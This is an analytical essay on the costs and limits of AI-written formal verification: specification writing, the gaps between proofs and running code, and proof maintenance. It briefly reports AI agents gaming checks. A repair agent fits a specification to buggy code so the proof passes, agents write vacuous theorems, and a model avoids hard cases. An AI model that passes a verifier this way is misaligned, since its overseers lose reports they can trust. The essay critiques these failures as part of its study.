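Because of the last step, an agent that can't prove a theorem gains nothing by quietly weakening it. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but someone who trusts Lean has to read only the specifications and processor model the proofs depend on, which total about 26,000 lines.

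Still, 26,000 lines are a lot to get right. That is more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, although the count includes the processor model, which later projects could reuse.

The human time that went into those lines is harder to establish. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports that researchers and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal statements, and that people reviewed every one. The agents also flagged about 1% of the proof for human review. The whole project took four weeks and its technical report has nine authors, which puts a rough limit on the time spent on specifications. If all nine had worked on it full time, the total would be 36 person-weeks, or about eight person-months, plus any help from unlisted colleagues.

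Reading alone could take up a good part of that. At an illustrative pace of 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the trusted lines once. The first version of seL4's abstract specification took four person-months. Specifying Signal may well have taken about as much human work as specifying seL4, even though its proofs took far less.

Signal is also an unusually good candidate. Its protocol is public and cryptographers have long studied what it should guarantee, so nobody had to learn from a client what the software should do. DeepMind's team also built partly on earlier verification of Signal done without AI. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only a small program built around the library for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal.

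*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a post by the cryptography company Succinct, describes a smaller project and shows more directly where the human time goes. The company used Claude to formalize results from a paper. The definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs and became the main human bottleneck. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and people had to check each line against the paper, so the team spent most of its time revising them until they were legible. Legibility matters more in a specification than in a proof, because an unclear specification takes people extra time whenever they read it.

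### Describing what code does and deciding what it should do

Research papers use "specification generation" to mean either describing what existing code does or stating what the code should do, whether or not it does so yet. AI has become good at describing code, but that doesn't mean the cost of specification is about to disappear.

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the strongest systems for describing code. Given a C program, a planning agent decides which functions and loops need specifications. A second agent writes them, guided by similar examples from a tutorial, and the verifier Frama-C checks them against the code. When a check fails, a repair agent looks for the cause, which may lie elsewhere in the program. For example, a proof about one function may fail because the specification of a function it calls is too weak. SpecAgent can strengthen the specification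 that caused the failure, whereas earlier systems kept rewriting the one that failed. Finally, a critique agent looks for specifications that are true but too weak.

On 50 programs from 14 public C repositories, SpecAgent's specifications had 96.82% precision (the share that were correct) and 88.95% recall (how much of a strong specification they captured). In a separate test, the verifier proved 604 of 811 target properties using SpecAgent's specifications, compared with 523 using those from the best competing system.

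*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team's paper on a related system, defines a correct specification as one that is consistent with the program's actual behaviour. That is the right test for a description, but a faithful specification has to match what people want, which differs from the program's behaviour whenever there is a bug.

Suppose that the program for finding the largest number in a list contains a typing error, with `<` where `>` should be:

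```
if a[n] < m { m := a[n]; }
```

The program now returns the smallest number. A model might guess from the name `Largest` that no element should exceed the result. The verifier would reject this, because the code doesn't do it. A repair agent that looks only for a specification the verifier will accept would then arrive at this one:

```
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> m <= a[k]
```

This specification requires the result to be no larger than any element, which correctly describes the faulty program. The proof would succeed, and the bug would become the specified behaviour. A careful agent might notice that the name doesn't match the code and report a bug instead, but it would be relying on its own judgement about the programmer's intentions, and the verifier can't confirm that judgement.

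AI agents writing verified security software in the language Ada/SPARK produced a faulty encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The encoder always used two bits for each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The contracts the agents wrote to specify the code's behavior had the same limitation, so every proof passed. Only the published test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

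Descriptions are still useful. To prove that a whole program has some property, a verifier usually needs to know what each function does, and people used to have to write those specifications by hand. In the tests of SpecAgent, the goal was to prove properties such as the absence of runtime errors, and the descriptions were intermediate steps in those proofs. *SpecSyn* states that human experts typically define the properties people want. AI-written descriptions therefore reduce the work of getting from a chosen goal to a proof, as AI-written invariants do, but not the work of choosing the goal.

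AI can reduce how much people have to specify. Suppose a program has 500 functions, of which outsiders can call only 20. People have to decide what those 20 should do, but what the other 480 do matters much less, as long as the 20 behave as intended. If AI specifies the 480, people have to specify only a twenty-fifth of the functions. The hours they spend would fall by a smaller proportion, because decisions about what users want tend to concern those 20.

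### What tests of AI-written specifications have measured

To find out whether AI can write faithful specifications, researchers need a way to grade them, and a proof checker can't do that.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, graded specifications by trying them on examples. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and gave six AI models the description of each exercise along with a working solution. The models had to write a specification in Rocq that related the input to the output. One of the exercises asks for a program that takes a list and sorts the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, leaving the others where they are. A good specification has three conditions:

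- The output contains the same numbers as the input.
- Numbers at the other positions don't move.
- The numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in increasing order.

For the input [9, 1, 1, 4], the right output is [4, 1, 1, 9]. The researchers had a model try to prove that the specification accepts correct input-output pairs like this one, an average of 756 per exercise. They also made small changes to the working solutions to produce wrong outputs, and collected ten wrong pairs per exercise. A specification failed as too weak if a model could prove that it accepted any of the wrong pairs.

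The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced specifications that passed every stage for only 46 of the 164 exercises, or 28.05%, even though a beginner could solve them. Specifications that human experts had written and reviewed did hardly any better when tested on the correct examples. Gemini wrote the proofs for all the specifications tested.

| Author of the specifications | Valid Rocq | Accepted the first example | Accepted all correct examples |
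|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 164 | 124 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

The 28% is clearly not the share of Gemini's specifications that were faithful, because a specification could also fail when Gemini couldn't find the proof that it accepted an example. Only 30% of the human specifications were proved to accept all the correct examples, and since most of them were presumably right, that low score mainly reflects weak proof-writing. The figure for Gemini's specifications that were valid Rocq was 36%, but this doesn't show that Gemini matched the experts, because it may have written valid Rocq mostly for the easier exercises.

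Yang and colleagues conclude that the models rarely misunderstood what a program was for. The models' main failure was writing invalid Rocq. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become far better at writing formal languages, so both this failure and the weak proofs are probably much rarer now. The study is weaker evidence about the harder part of specification, because each exercise came with a clear description and a working solution, and a model that merely described the solution would have done well.

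The study also provides a rare figure for human effort. Writing and reviewing the 164 reference specifications took several person-weeks. If "several" means three to six, each exercise took about 45 to 90 minutes on average. This suggests that having trained experts write a formal specification is affordable when the program's purpose is already clear, at least for small functions.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 303 C functions from 60 programs. VeriFast is a verifier for programs that handle memory directly. Three of the researchers wrote ten of the programs so that no model could have seen their answers in training. The models received the intended behaviour of each function, in English or in VeriFast's notation, and had to add whatever VeriFast needed to verify the function. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of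 the results.

Much of what the models had to write, though, was help for the proof, not a statement of what the function should do. In one example from the paper, a function adds a value to the end of a linked list, a chain of items in which each points to the next. The function has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of help for the verifier, but its specification is only two lines. The first line requires the input to be a list that doesn't loop back on itself, and the second requires the same of the output. A function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy both.

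Fan and colleagues corrected a sample of the failures by hand and traced 94% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of verifiers like VeriFast. The 31.4% figure therefore mostly measures proof-writing skill. The best results came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken.

In the same study, the models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of the specifications and 91.0% of the code, which are more direct measures of faithfulness. When asked to help verify a function, they therefore changed what the code did about one time in eleven. Developers can easily prevent this by forbidding edits to the code, as SpecAgent does. Changes to the specification are harder to catch when the only original is in English. With an 8% error rate, a program with 20 specifications would have only a 19% chance of having no specification errors if errors were independent. In practice,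 errors probably cluster in the difficult functions, which would make an error-free set more likely.

Both studies show models failing mainly at notation and proof, where progress has been fast. Neither study tests a model on a vague request from a client who hasn't decided what they want, which is where the pessimists expect most of the cost.

### Testing a specification against examples

Yang and colleagues' grading method can also help developers catch bad specifications. It needs only a description, the form of the inputs and outputs, and some examples of right and wrong behaviour, so developers can use it before they write the program. The examples show what people want the program to do, and they are much easier to supply than formal statements. A client who cannot read Rocq can still say that [9, 1, 1, 4] should become [4, 1, 1, 9].

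Testing a specification on correct outputs can show that it is too strict, because it will reject some of them, but only an incorrect output can show that it is too weak. Suppose a model leaves out the condition that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. The specification still accepts the correct output [4, 1, 1, 9], but it also accepts [0, 1, 1, 0], where the program has replaced the 4 and the 9 with zeros.

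Correct examples can also reveal an impossible assumption. If a model added the condition `requires |a| < 0` to the program that finds the largest number in a list, the program would have to work only for lists of negative length. No such lists exist, so Dafny would accept almost any false claim about the result. Checking one ordinary list against the condition would show that something was wrong.

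The evidence that testing specifications against examples works is encouraging but indirect. Across the six models, 107 specifications accepted all the correct examples, and the wrong examples exposed none of these as too weak. Yang and colleagues infer that a specification that passes many varied tests is usually precise, partly because short programs leave little room for error. But the check for weakness was fairly limited. A model first judged whether the specification accepted the wrong output, and attempted a proof only if it thought so. If it wrongly thought the specification rejected the output, the flaw went unnoticed.

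The supply of examples is a bigger problem. The researchers had hundreds for each exercise because HumanEval comes with solutions that people trust. A company building something new has no trusted solution to generate them from, and a client may be willing to supply only ten. This is less of a problem for software that implements an established standard, because standards often come with test values, like those that exposed the FrodoKEM error. Existing software can also expose errors. The agents writing in Ada/SPARK also swapped two fields when computing keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. All the proofs passed again, and the mistake showed up only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, the most widely used version.

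Some properties can't be specified with examples of inputs and outputs. Forward secrecy, for instance, is a claim about everything an attacker could do after stealing a key, so a list of sample messages would barely test it.

### Changing the code to see whether the specification notices

Instead of asking people for wrong outputs, developers can break the program on purpose and check whether the specification still holds. SpecSyn automates this by generating versions of the code that behave differently from the original and checking the specification against each one. If too many versions pass, it gives them to the model and asks for a stronger specification, repeating the process until enough versions fail or it runs out of attempts.

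Researchers have measured this method better than any of the others. SpecSyn's specifications had a precision above 90% and an average recall above 75%, the highest of the systems compared on recall. The test programs averaged 456 lines, and seven had more than 1,000, whereas programs in earlier collections had fewer than 50. On real verification tasks, SpecSyn's specifications led to proofs of 1,022 of 1,421 target properties, compared with 883 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Removing any component made SpecSyn perform worse.

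The method measures strength, though, and a strong specification can be unfaithful. In the program with the typing error, one obvious alteration is to change `<` back to `>`, which repairs the program. The repaired program would fail the specification that describes the faulty behaviour, and the method would count this failure in the specification's favour.

The result also depends on which alterations are used. For the sorting exercise, a typical alteration would sort the numbers in the wrong order. Even the weak specification that allows [0, 1, 1, 0] would rule this out, because it still requires increasing order. Only an alteration that changed the numbers themselves would show what the specification was missing. SpecSyn also counts an altered program as rejected whenever the verifier fails to prove that it meets the specification. The verifier sometimes fails on programs that do meet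 their specifications, so some of those rejections may be accidental.

DeepMind's team used a more convincing version of the test on Signal. It reintroduced two real bugs, both fixed long ago, into a copy of the library. The agents then proved that each altered version was insecure, and a proof checker accepted both proofs. These proofs show that the agents had not merely failed to find a proof of security. The bugs are also better evidence than random changes because real programmers had made them. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known, so people could have had them in mind when they wrote the specification.

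The test also helps to interpret the main result. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a Wired report that DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it examined. That result alone could mean either that the code is sound or that the specification is too weak to expose its flaws. The two old bugs make it more likely that the code is sound.

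### Comparing independent specifications

Another remedy is to have two people or models formalize the same request without seeing each other's work, and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. If the proof succeeds, any mistake in one version must also be in the other. If the versions differ, a model can look for a case that satisfies one but not the other.

This could work well for ambiguous requests, such as Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list. If two models handle that request differently, the user can compare their results for one short list and choose one in a few seconds, without reading formal notation.

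Comparing two models' specifications works less well if both models make the same mistake. Suppose each model misreads 10% of requests. If the misreadings are independent, both models go wrong in only 1% of cases, and even then they may go wrong in different ways. But if the wording of the request always causes the misreading, both models misread the same 10% in the same way, and comparing the specifications reveals none of the errors. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share many assumptions, so the rate of shared errors probably lies between these extremes. Having a person write one of the specifications would help, but would bring back the cost that AI was meant to remove.

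Researchers have used equivalence proofs to grade specifications, but their results don't show how many mistakes a second version would catch. Yang and colleagues discuss CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden human-written one, write a program, and prove the program correct. The success rate was 0.621%, but little can be inferred from this about the specifications, because a model could fail at any step. Another benchmark, VeriEquivBench, uses the Dafny verifier to check whether AI-written code and an AI-written specification are equivalent. The code then serves as a sort of second formalization of the request, but a single misunderstanding can easily affect both the code and the specification.

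Checking a specification by proving it equivalent to a second one used to be impractical because the proofs were too difficult. As AI gets better at proof, this precaution takes little effort. It is still unclear how often it finds a mistake that the other methods miss.

### Explaining the specification to the people who need it

Examples, alterations and second versions can suggest that a specification is wrong. Somebody still has to approve it, and the people who know what the software is for usually can't read Lean or Rocq. A model could translate the formal statement back into plain language so that they can check whether it matches what they meant.

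The sorting exercise shows how an accurate plain-language version of a specification can still mislead. In plain language, the weak specification reads roughly: "Numbers at the other positions stay where they are, and the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on end up in increasing order." Most people would approve it, because they would assume that sorting a list doesn't change the numbers in it and would not notice that the specification doesn't require this.

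The translation of the formal statement may also be inaccurate. If the same model wrote the statement from the client's request, it may repeat the request instead of explaining what the statement says. Using a separate model that sees only the formal text avoids this problem, but nothing checks that model's translation, so the client's approval still depends on a model's accuracy.

Showing the client what a specification allows is probably safer than paraphrasing it. A tool could show that the specification accepts [0, 1, 1, 0] as a correct answer for [9, 1, 1, 4], and the client would object at once. A checker can confirm that the specification accepts this answer, so the client doesn't have to trust the model's explanation. But the tool has to find a case that exposes a mistake among many that don't, and a client who has approved fifty sensible cases may stop paying attention before reaching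 it.

Style matters for reviewers who can read formal notation. Yang and colleagues compared human specifications that defined small recursive functions with versions that avoided them. The versions without these functions were longer, less readable, and harder for Gemini to prove things about. The experts used such functions in about 40% of their specifications, and the three strongest models used them about as often, which suggests that the models had learned some sense of how to write a clear specification. Succinct's experience suggests that models still needed to improve at writing larger sets of definitions.

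None of these studies measures how often human approval catches an unfaithful specification. DeepMind's researchers reviewed every specification for Signal, and Succinct's team read every line of its definitions, but neither team planted errors to see how many reviewers would find. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by weakening some of a set of specifications that experts trust and asking reviewers to pick out the weakened ones, first from the formal text, then from a paraphrase, and then from a few odd cases. The results would show how much of the approval can safely be left to people who know the business but not the mathematics.

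## What a checked proof leaves uncovered and what it costs to keep valid

Even if AI writes a valid proof for a specification that exactly matches what users want, the program can still fail, because the proof is about a formal model and the program that runs may differ from it. The program will also change, and the change may break the proof. Making proofs less expensive to write does not obviously solve either problem.

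### Two bugs in a verified compression library

The compression library lean-zip shows how much a proof can cover and what it leaves uncovered. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean as an alternative to zlib, a widely used C library, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it gives back the original.

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the agents could prove theorems about the same functions they compiled and ran, without copying the program into a separate formal model. It is hard to get a proof much closer to the program without proving things about the machine code.

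kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent. The post's author first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on code it believed to be free of bugs. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which executed the code more than 105 million times, and wrote 48 malicious files based on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs.

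One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking whether the file was large enough to contain the item. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The agents had proved theorems about compression and decompression but none about the archive reader.

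A proof about the archive reader would have helped only if someone had thought to specify that the reader must never request more memory than the file's size justifies. Lean's logic does not represent a computer running out of memory, so a theorem that the reader correctly extracts every valid archive could be true of a reader with this bug.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculates the sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the archive header gives the largest possible size, the sum becomes:

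*(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23*

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had this flaw. No theorem about lean-zip's functions could have exposed it, because in Lean's logic an array of *n* bytes always has room for *n* bytes.

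Runtime flaws can also affect proof checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how the security company used a different runtime bug to make Lean display a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The checker's logical rules were not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the bug in the next version.

The two lean-zip bugs were both in unverified code, but they have different implications for cost. Every Lean program shares the runtime, so one repair protects all of them, and many projects could share the cost of verifying the runtime. The archive reader belongs to lean-zip alone, so its developers would have to specify and verify it themselves. The post compares the result to an earlier fuzzing study of CompCert, which found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

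Lean-zip did well under heavy attack partly because of its proofs and partly because Lean, like Rust, prevents most memory errors in ordinary code. An unverified compression library in Lean would probably have had few memory errors too. The proofs' distinctive contribution is to show that the library returns the right data, which a fuzzer looking for crashes barely tests.

### Models that don't match the code

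Most software is not written in Lean, so someone must describe it in a formal language before proving anything about it. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can do this for eleven real systems, using TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. AI models did well on small components, such as a spinlock, which makes one thread wait while another uses shared data. They did badly on large ones, such as an implementation of Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across several servers.

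Tolmach and Klaus report that the descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance, meaning agreement with the real code's behavior. In one case, the benchmark's developers asked Claude to describe the version of Raft in Etcd, a database that many companies use to coordinate their servers. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

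A subtler error was in the AI-written description of ZooKeeper, which also coordinates servers. During an election, ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote it has received from each server, but the description kept every vote. If a server voted for candidate B and then switched to C, the description would still contain the vote for B. A proof about the description would therefore cover elections that can't happen in ZooKeeper and might miss some that can.

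These results come from a benchmark published in September 2025, so newer models would probably score higher. But the Etcd error could be hard to eliminate, because a model that has read a lot about a famous design may describe it from memory instead of describing the code. A proof checker wouldn't catch this error, since it would accept a proof about either the design or the code.

A correct description is not enough if the code departs from it. Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, describes how this happened to a feature it had carefully verified. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, so when they accept a transaction, they can check only the sender's balance from a few blocks earlier. The sender may have spent the money since then. To keep enough in the account for fees, Monad generally stops transactions from taking the balance below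 a reserve of 10 MON, its currency, except to pay fees. The company proved in Rocq that under this rule, the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, without help from AI.

The theorem was about a model of the rule, not the C++ code. To save time, that code runs many transactions at once using provisional balances, and later checks whether those balances were good enough. The company had recently relaxed this check. If a transaction transfers 1 MON from an account that seems to hold 100, it doesn't matter if the account really holds 99, so the code would record only that the transaction needs at least 1. The developers who made this change had not explained it well to the rest of the team. The code for the reserve rule read a provisional balance without recording what balance it required, so a transaction could pass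 the reserve test based on an outdated balance.

As a result, a computer on Monad's test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The others kept running because the bug appeared only when transactions overlapped in certain ways. The company fixed the bug long before the main network launched. It has since proved that the C++ function matches the model, and says an earlier proof would have exposed the bug.

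In June 2026, the company gave the faulty code and the design document to Claude Opus 4.8, which failed to find the bug in repeated trials. Claude found the bug after the company provided a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample. The specification therefore helped find the bug even without a proof, though the company tried this on only a few bugs.

### Connecting the proof to the running program

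One way to connect a proof to real code is to translate the code into the proof assistant's language by fixed rules instead of having an AI model interpret it. Category Labs does this for C++ with a tool that copies the program's structure into Rocq, along with a formal account of what each C++ construct does. People still have to trust the translation, so the tool keeps it simple. An error in a translation rule is easier to deal with than an error in one AI-written description, because correcting the rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it.

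This method exposed a bug in code that hashes two neighbouring 32-byte blocks of data together. The code found the first block and kept reading into the second. C++ does not allow a program to read past the end of one array into another, even when the two are next to each other in memory. A compiler may assume that programs never do this and generate incorrect code for one that does. In the company's small demonstration of a similar mistake, the compiled program overwrote the number 123 with 0 in memory and then returned 123.

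Translation tools also fail on some code. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes an attempt to translate part of the Linux kernel from Rust to Lean. The translator, Aeneas, doesn't support unions, which let a program read the same block of memory as different types of data. The code's parser depended on a union, so Aeneas produced no translation of the parser. The team replaced the union with an array of 40 bytes and added compile-time checks that every size and position matched the real kernel. This solved the problem, but it took specialist work that would have been needed even with a better prover.

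Another approach is to prove the theorem about the compiled machine code. Then nobody has to trust the compiler, and the proof covers any runtime code included in the program. Nobody could have proved that lean-zip's compiled program had no memory errors until somebody fixed the overflow in Lean's runtime. Chaudhuri and colleagues used this approach for Signal.

Leip, whose team at the security company Zellic has done the same for a program on x86 processors, shows how much more there is to prove. Before an ordinary C program starts its own work on Linux, a standard library called glibc sets up memory and chooses versions of common routines to suit the processor. On x86, this typically involves about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler RISC-V setup that Anthropic and Theorem used. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the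 processor Zellic chose, compared with 14 and four in the simpler library.

By making these long proofs affordable, AI helps close the gap between model and program. But the x86 theorem still assumes that the program runs in a single thread on one particular type of processor, that nothing outside interferes with it, and that requests to Linux for memory always succeed. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's setup. The memory assumption would exclude the situation in which lean-zip's archive reader crashed, so a proof that relied on it could have missed that bug.

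Andrews and Zhang relied on testing to check that their Lean copies of CPython's functions matched the originals, using at least 50,000 tricky inputs for each function. This requires no formal model of C or of a processor, and it can start with any function.

Tests can miss rare differences between a copy and the original code. Testing 50,000 random inputs has less than a 1% chance of missing an error that affects one input in 10,000, but about a 95% chance of missing one that affects one in a million. Andrews and Zhang's agents improved these odds by choosing awkward inputs, but this helped only with the kinds of awkward input they tried. Their copy of Python's fast JSON encoder assumed that requests for memory always succeed, which allowed a valid proof of something that isn't true of real Python. The project also tested the proved statements against real Python, which revealed this and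 several similar errors.

Many of the early theorems established almost nothing. Andrews and Zhang had asked the agents to prove at least one thing about every function, but a later review found that fewer than half of the functions it checked had worthwhile proofs. One theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is true even of a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the theorem, and rejects the theorem if so.

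Making the copies trustworthy took repeated work. For the file that implements Python's enumerations, the number of accepted functions rose from 21 of 39 after the first review to 35 after the third, fell to 29 after the seventh and reached 37 after the ninth. The number can fall because when a reviewer finds that a proof is wrong about real Python, the project withdraws everything that depends on it. So even when AI writes all the proofs, checking that they are about the right program can still be a substantial part of the work.

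### The 1979 objection

The gap between model and program is already there when the proof is finished, and the proof then has to be maintained as the program changes. In a 1979 critique of formal verification, which Donaldson quotes, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification." They wrote that a researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it would then stay the same, but real programs have to change. They saw no reason to expect the changed program to be easier to verify than the original.

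"Discontinuous" means a small change to a program can have large effects. In seL4, for example, a new feature could break invariants that the proofs about every other feature relied on. Reply capabilities, a feature that gives programs permission to answer a message from another program, took about a person-year to re-verify.

That person-year partly supports the objection. It is six times as long as the team spent writing all of the kernel's C code once the design was settled, and a company that releases new features every month could hardly accept such delays. But Klein and colleagues put the re-verification at about 17% of the original proof effort. That is a lot for a change to less than 5% of the code, but much less than verifying the original program took.

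Cheap proofs weaken the objection even if nobody can repair an old proof. In 1979, verifying a program again took an expert years. If AI can write the whole proof for $10,000, a developer who releases one new version a year can discard the old proof and buy another. Weekly releases would cost $520,000 a year, far too much for most products. That would fall to $26,000 if repairing the old proof cost 5% as much as writing a new one, or to $5,200 without any repair if new proofs became 100 times cheaper. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that repair matters most for software that changes often and whose proofs are still expensive.

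### How well AI repairs proofs

A proof can break even when the program's behaviour stays the same. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. Suppose a Lean function returns the last digit of a number:

```
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
```

A programmer tidying up the code might move the calculation into a separate function:

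```
private def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

`lastDigit` still returns the same result for every input. But if a proof begins by replacing `lastDigit` with its definition, that step now produces `helper n` instead of `n % 10`, and the next step may fail.

Mandiga and Li made 458 such changes to small programs, used Lean to prove that each one preserved the program's behaviour, and then checked the original proofs without altering them. When the change moved code into a separate function, an average of only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked. The rate for three AI models specialised in proof was between 13% and 27%.

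Most of the broken proofs needed very little repair. Mandiga and Li tried changing a single name, by a rule fixed in advance, and this repaired 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. In the example above, the repair would be to have the proof replace `helper` with its definition too. But the programs were tiny, and half of those with human-written proofs had only one line of code, so the results are weak evidence about a change that disturbs invariants across a whole kernel.

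Proofs also break when the tools change and the program doesn't. Donaldson's example was Amazon's trouble with unstable Dafny proofs, and he suggests that an AI agent could watch for such failures and adjust the solver's settings or the annotations until the proofs work again. The best record of this kind of repair comes from mathematics. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive of 211 formalization projects, with 3.2 million lines of Lean, that AI agents maintain. Each new version of Lean and its mathematics library can break some of the projects:

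| Upgrade to Lean version | Projects tested | Projects that broke | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 | 2% |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 | 51% |

In the latest upgrade, agents worked on repairing the projects that broke. After some follow-up work to make the repaired projects fit together, the archive passed all its checks. This is useful evidence because the breaks came from real upgrades and the projects had many different authors. It is also a favourable case, since the theorems meant the same thing before and after the upgrade and nobody had to decide what to prove.

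De Millo, Lipton and Perlis worried about proofs breaking when what a program does changes, and the evidence on this consists mostly of individual cases. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes one in a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. Its developers wanted it to handle data that programs can overwrite. If data never changes, an old object can point only to objects that existed when the program created it. Once programs can overwrite data, an old object can point to a newer one. The collector's old invariant ruled this out and so no longer held, which meant a small correction to the proof would not have been enough.

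People first strengthened the code, the specification and the proof, and OpenAI's agent Codex then repaired what was still broken. The main theorem, that the objects a program can still reach keep the same connections after garbage collection, did not change. This work resembles the reply-capability change in seL4 much more than renaming a function does.

In another case, from January 2026, Category Labs considered letting Monad's users choose their own reserve instead of keeping it fixed at 10 MON. With almost no help, Codex updated the old formal model and proved again that every accepted transaction could pay its fee, but in the process it designed its own version of the feature. When the company asked it to look for a counterexample to the human design, it found a mistake on the first attempt.

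*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) also automates the change to the code. Its system, ACDC, tests a verified compiler and gives any failures to a coding agent, which fixes the compiler and updates the affected proofs. Earlier repair tools mostly dealt with changes to theorems and data types, or needed a person to supply the important missing steps.

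Repair was much less reliable a short time ago. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026) describes a slow and often circular process in which fixing one error introduced another. The model sometimes lost its place in long sessions, and it avoided difficult cases in favour of easy ones. Some of the trouble came from its tools, because it had to edit files and run the compiler without seeing the state of the proof at each step.

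None of these studies follows a verified program through years of ordinary changes and records the cost of each proof repair. They also don't show how often developers would make those repairs. Category Labs takes verification seriously and has AI agents that are good at it, but in mid-2026 its proof about Monad's parallel execution still described a simplified version of the code from before February 2025. The company is now porting the proof to the current code.

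### Which cost is falling

The work of maintaining proofs seems to be shrinking faster than the work of connecting them to real programs. An agent repairing a proof starts from the old proof and can run the checker to see whether the repair worked. An agent writing a formal model has no such test, unless somebody has built a trusted translator or can compare the model with the running program. Connecting proofs to programs should still get easier, because developers can reuse a good model of a processor or a language many times. But each project will have its own unverified parts and assumptions, like lean-zip's archive reader, and somebody has to notice them.

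How a proof is connected to the program also affects upkeep. When the source code changes, a mechanical translator can produce a new model, but a hand-written model has to be rewritten and tested again. A proof about machine code may need repair even when the source stays the same, because a new compiler version can produce different instructions. Machine-code proofs leave the smallest gap but may therefore need the most repair work, which is affordable only if AI does it.

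Keeping a program verified also takes more than repairing the proof. When a developer adds a feature, the old specification may forbid the new behaviour or fail to mention it, and repairing the proof cannot settle what the new specification should require. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides some evidence on this. It adds formal specifications to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems reported in public Python projects and the changes that fixed them. AI agents solved many more of the problems when they received a correct specification of the fixed code. When they had to write the specification themselves, they did no better than with none, because their specifications left out some of the behaviour that the problem report asked for.

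## Whether developers adopt verification when the price falls

AI has made proofs much cheaper to write and seems to be making them cheaper to maintain. If price kept developers away from verification, some should now be starting to adopt it. A few companies adopted it even at the old prices, and their reasons suggest who else might want it at a lower price.

### Why Amazon verified its authorization engine

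When a program requests a file from Amazon Web Services (AWS), software called an authorization engine checks the customer's access rules and allows or refuses the request. More than 200 services use this engine. According to AWS, it handles over 1.2 billion requests a second, so an error affecting one request in a billion would occur about once a second.

In 2024, after four years of work, Amazon replaced its authorization engine with a formally verified one. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues give a business reason in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. The old engine worked, but after about a decade its engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complex change was safe. Even a change meant only to make the engine faster might alter a decision that customers depended on.

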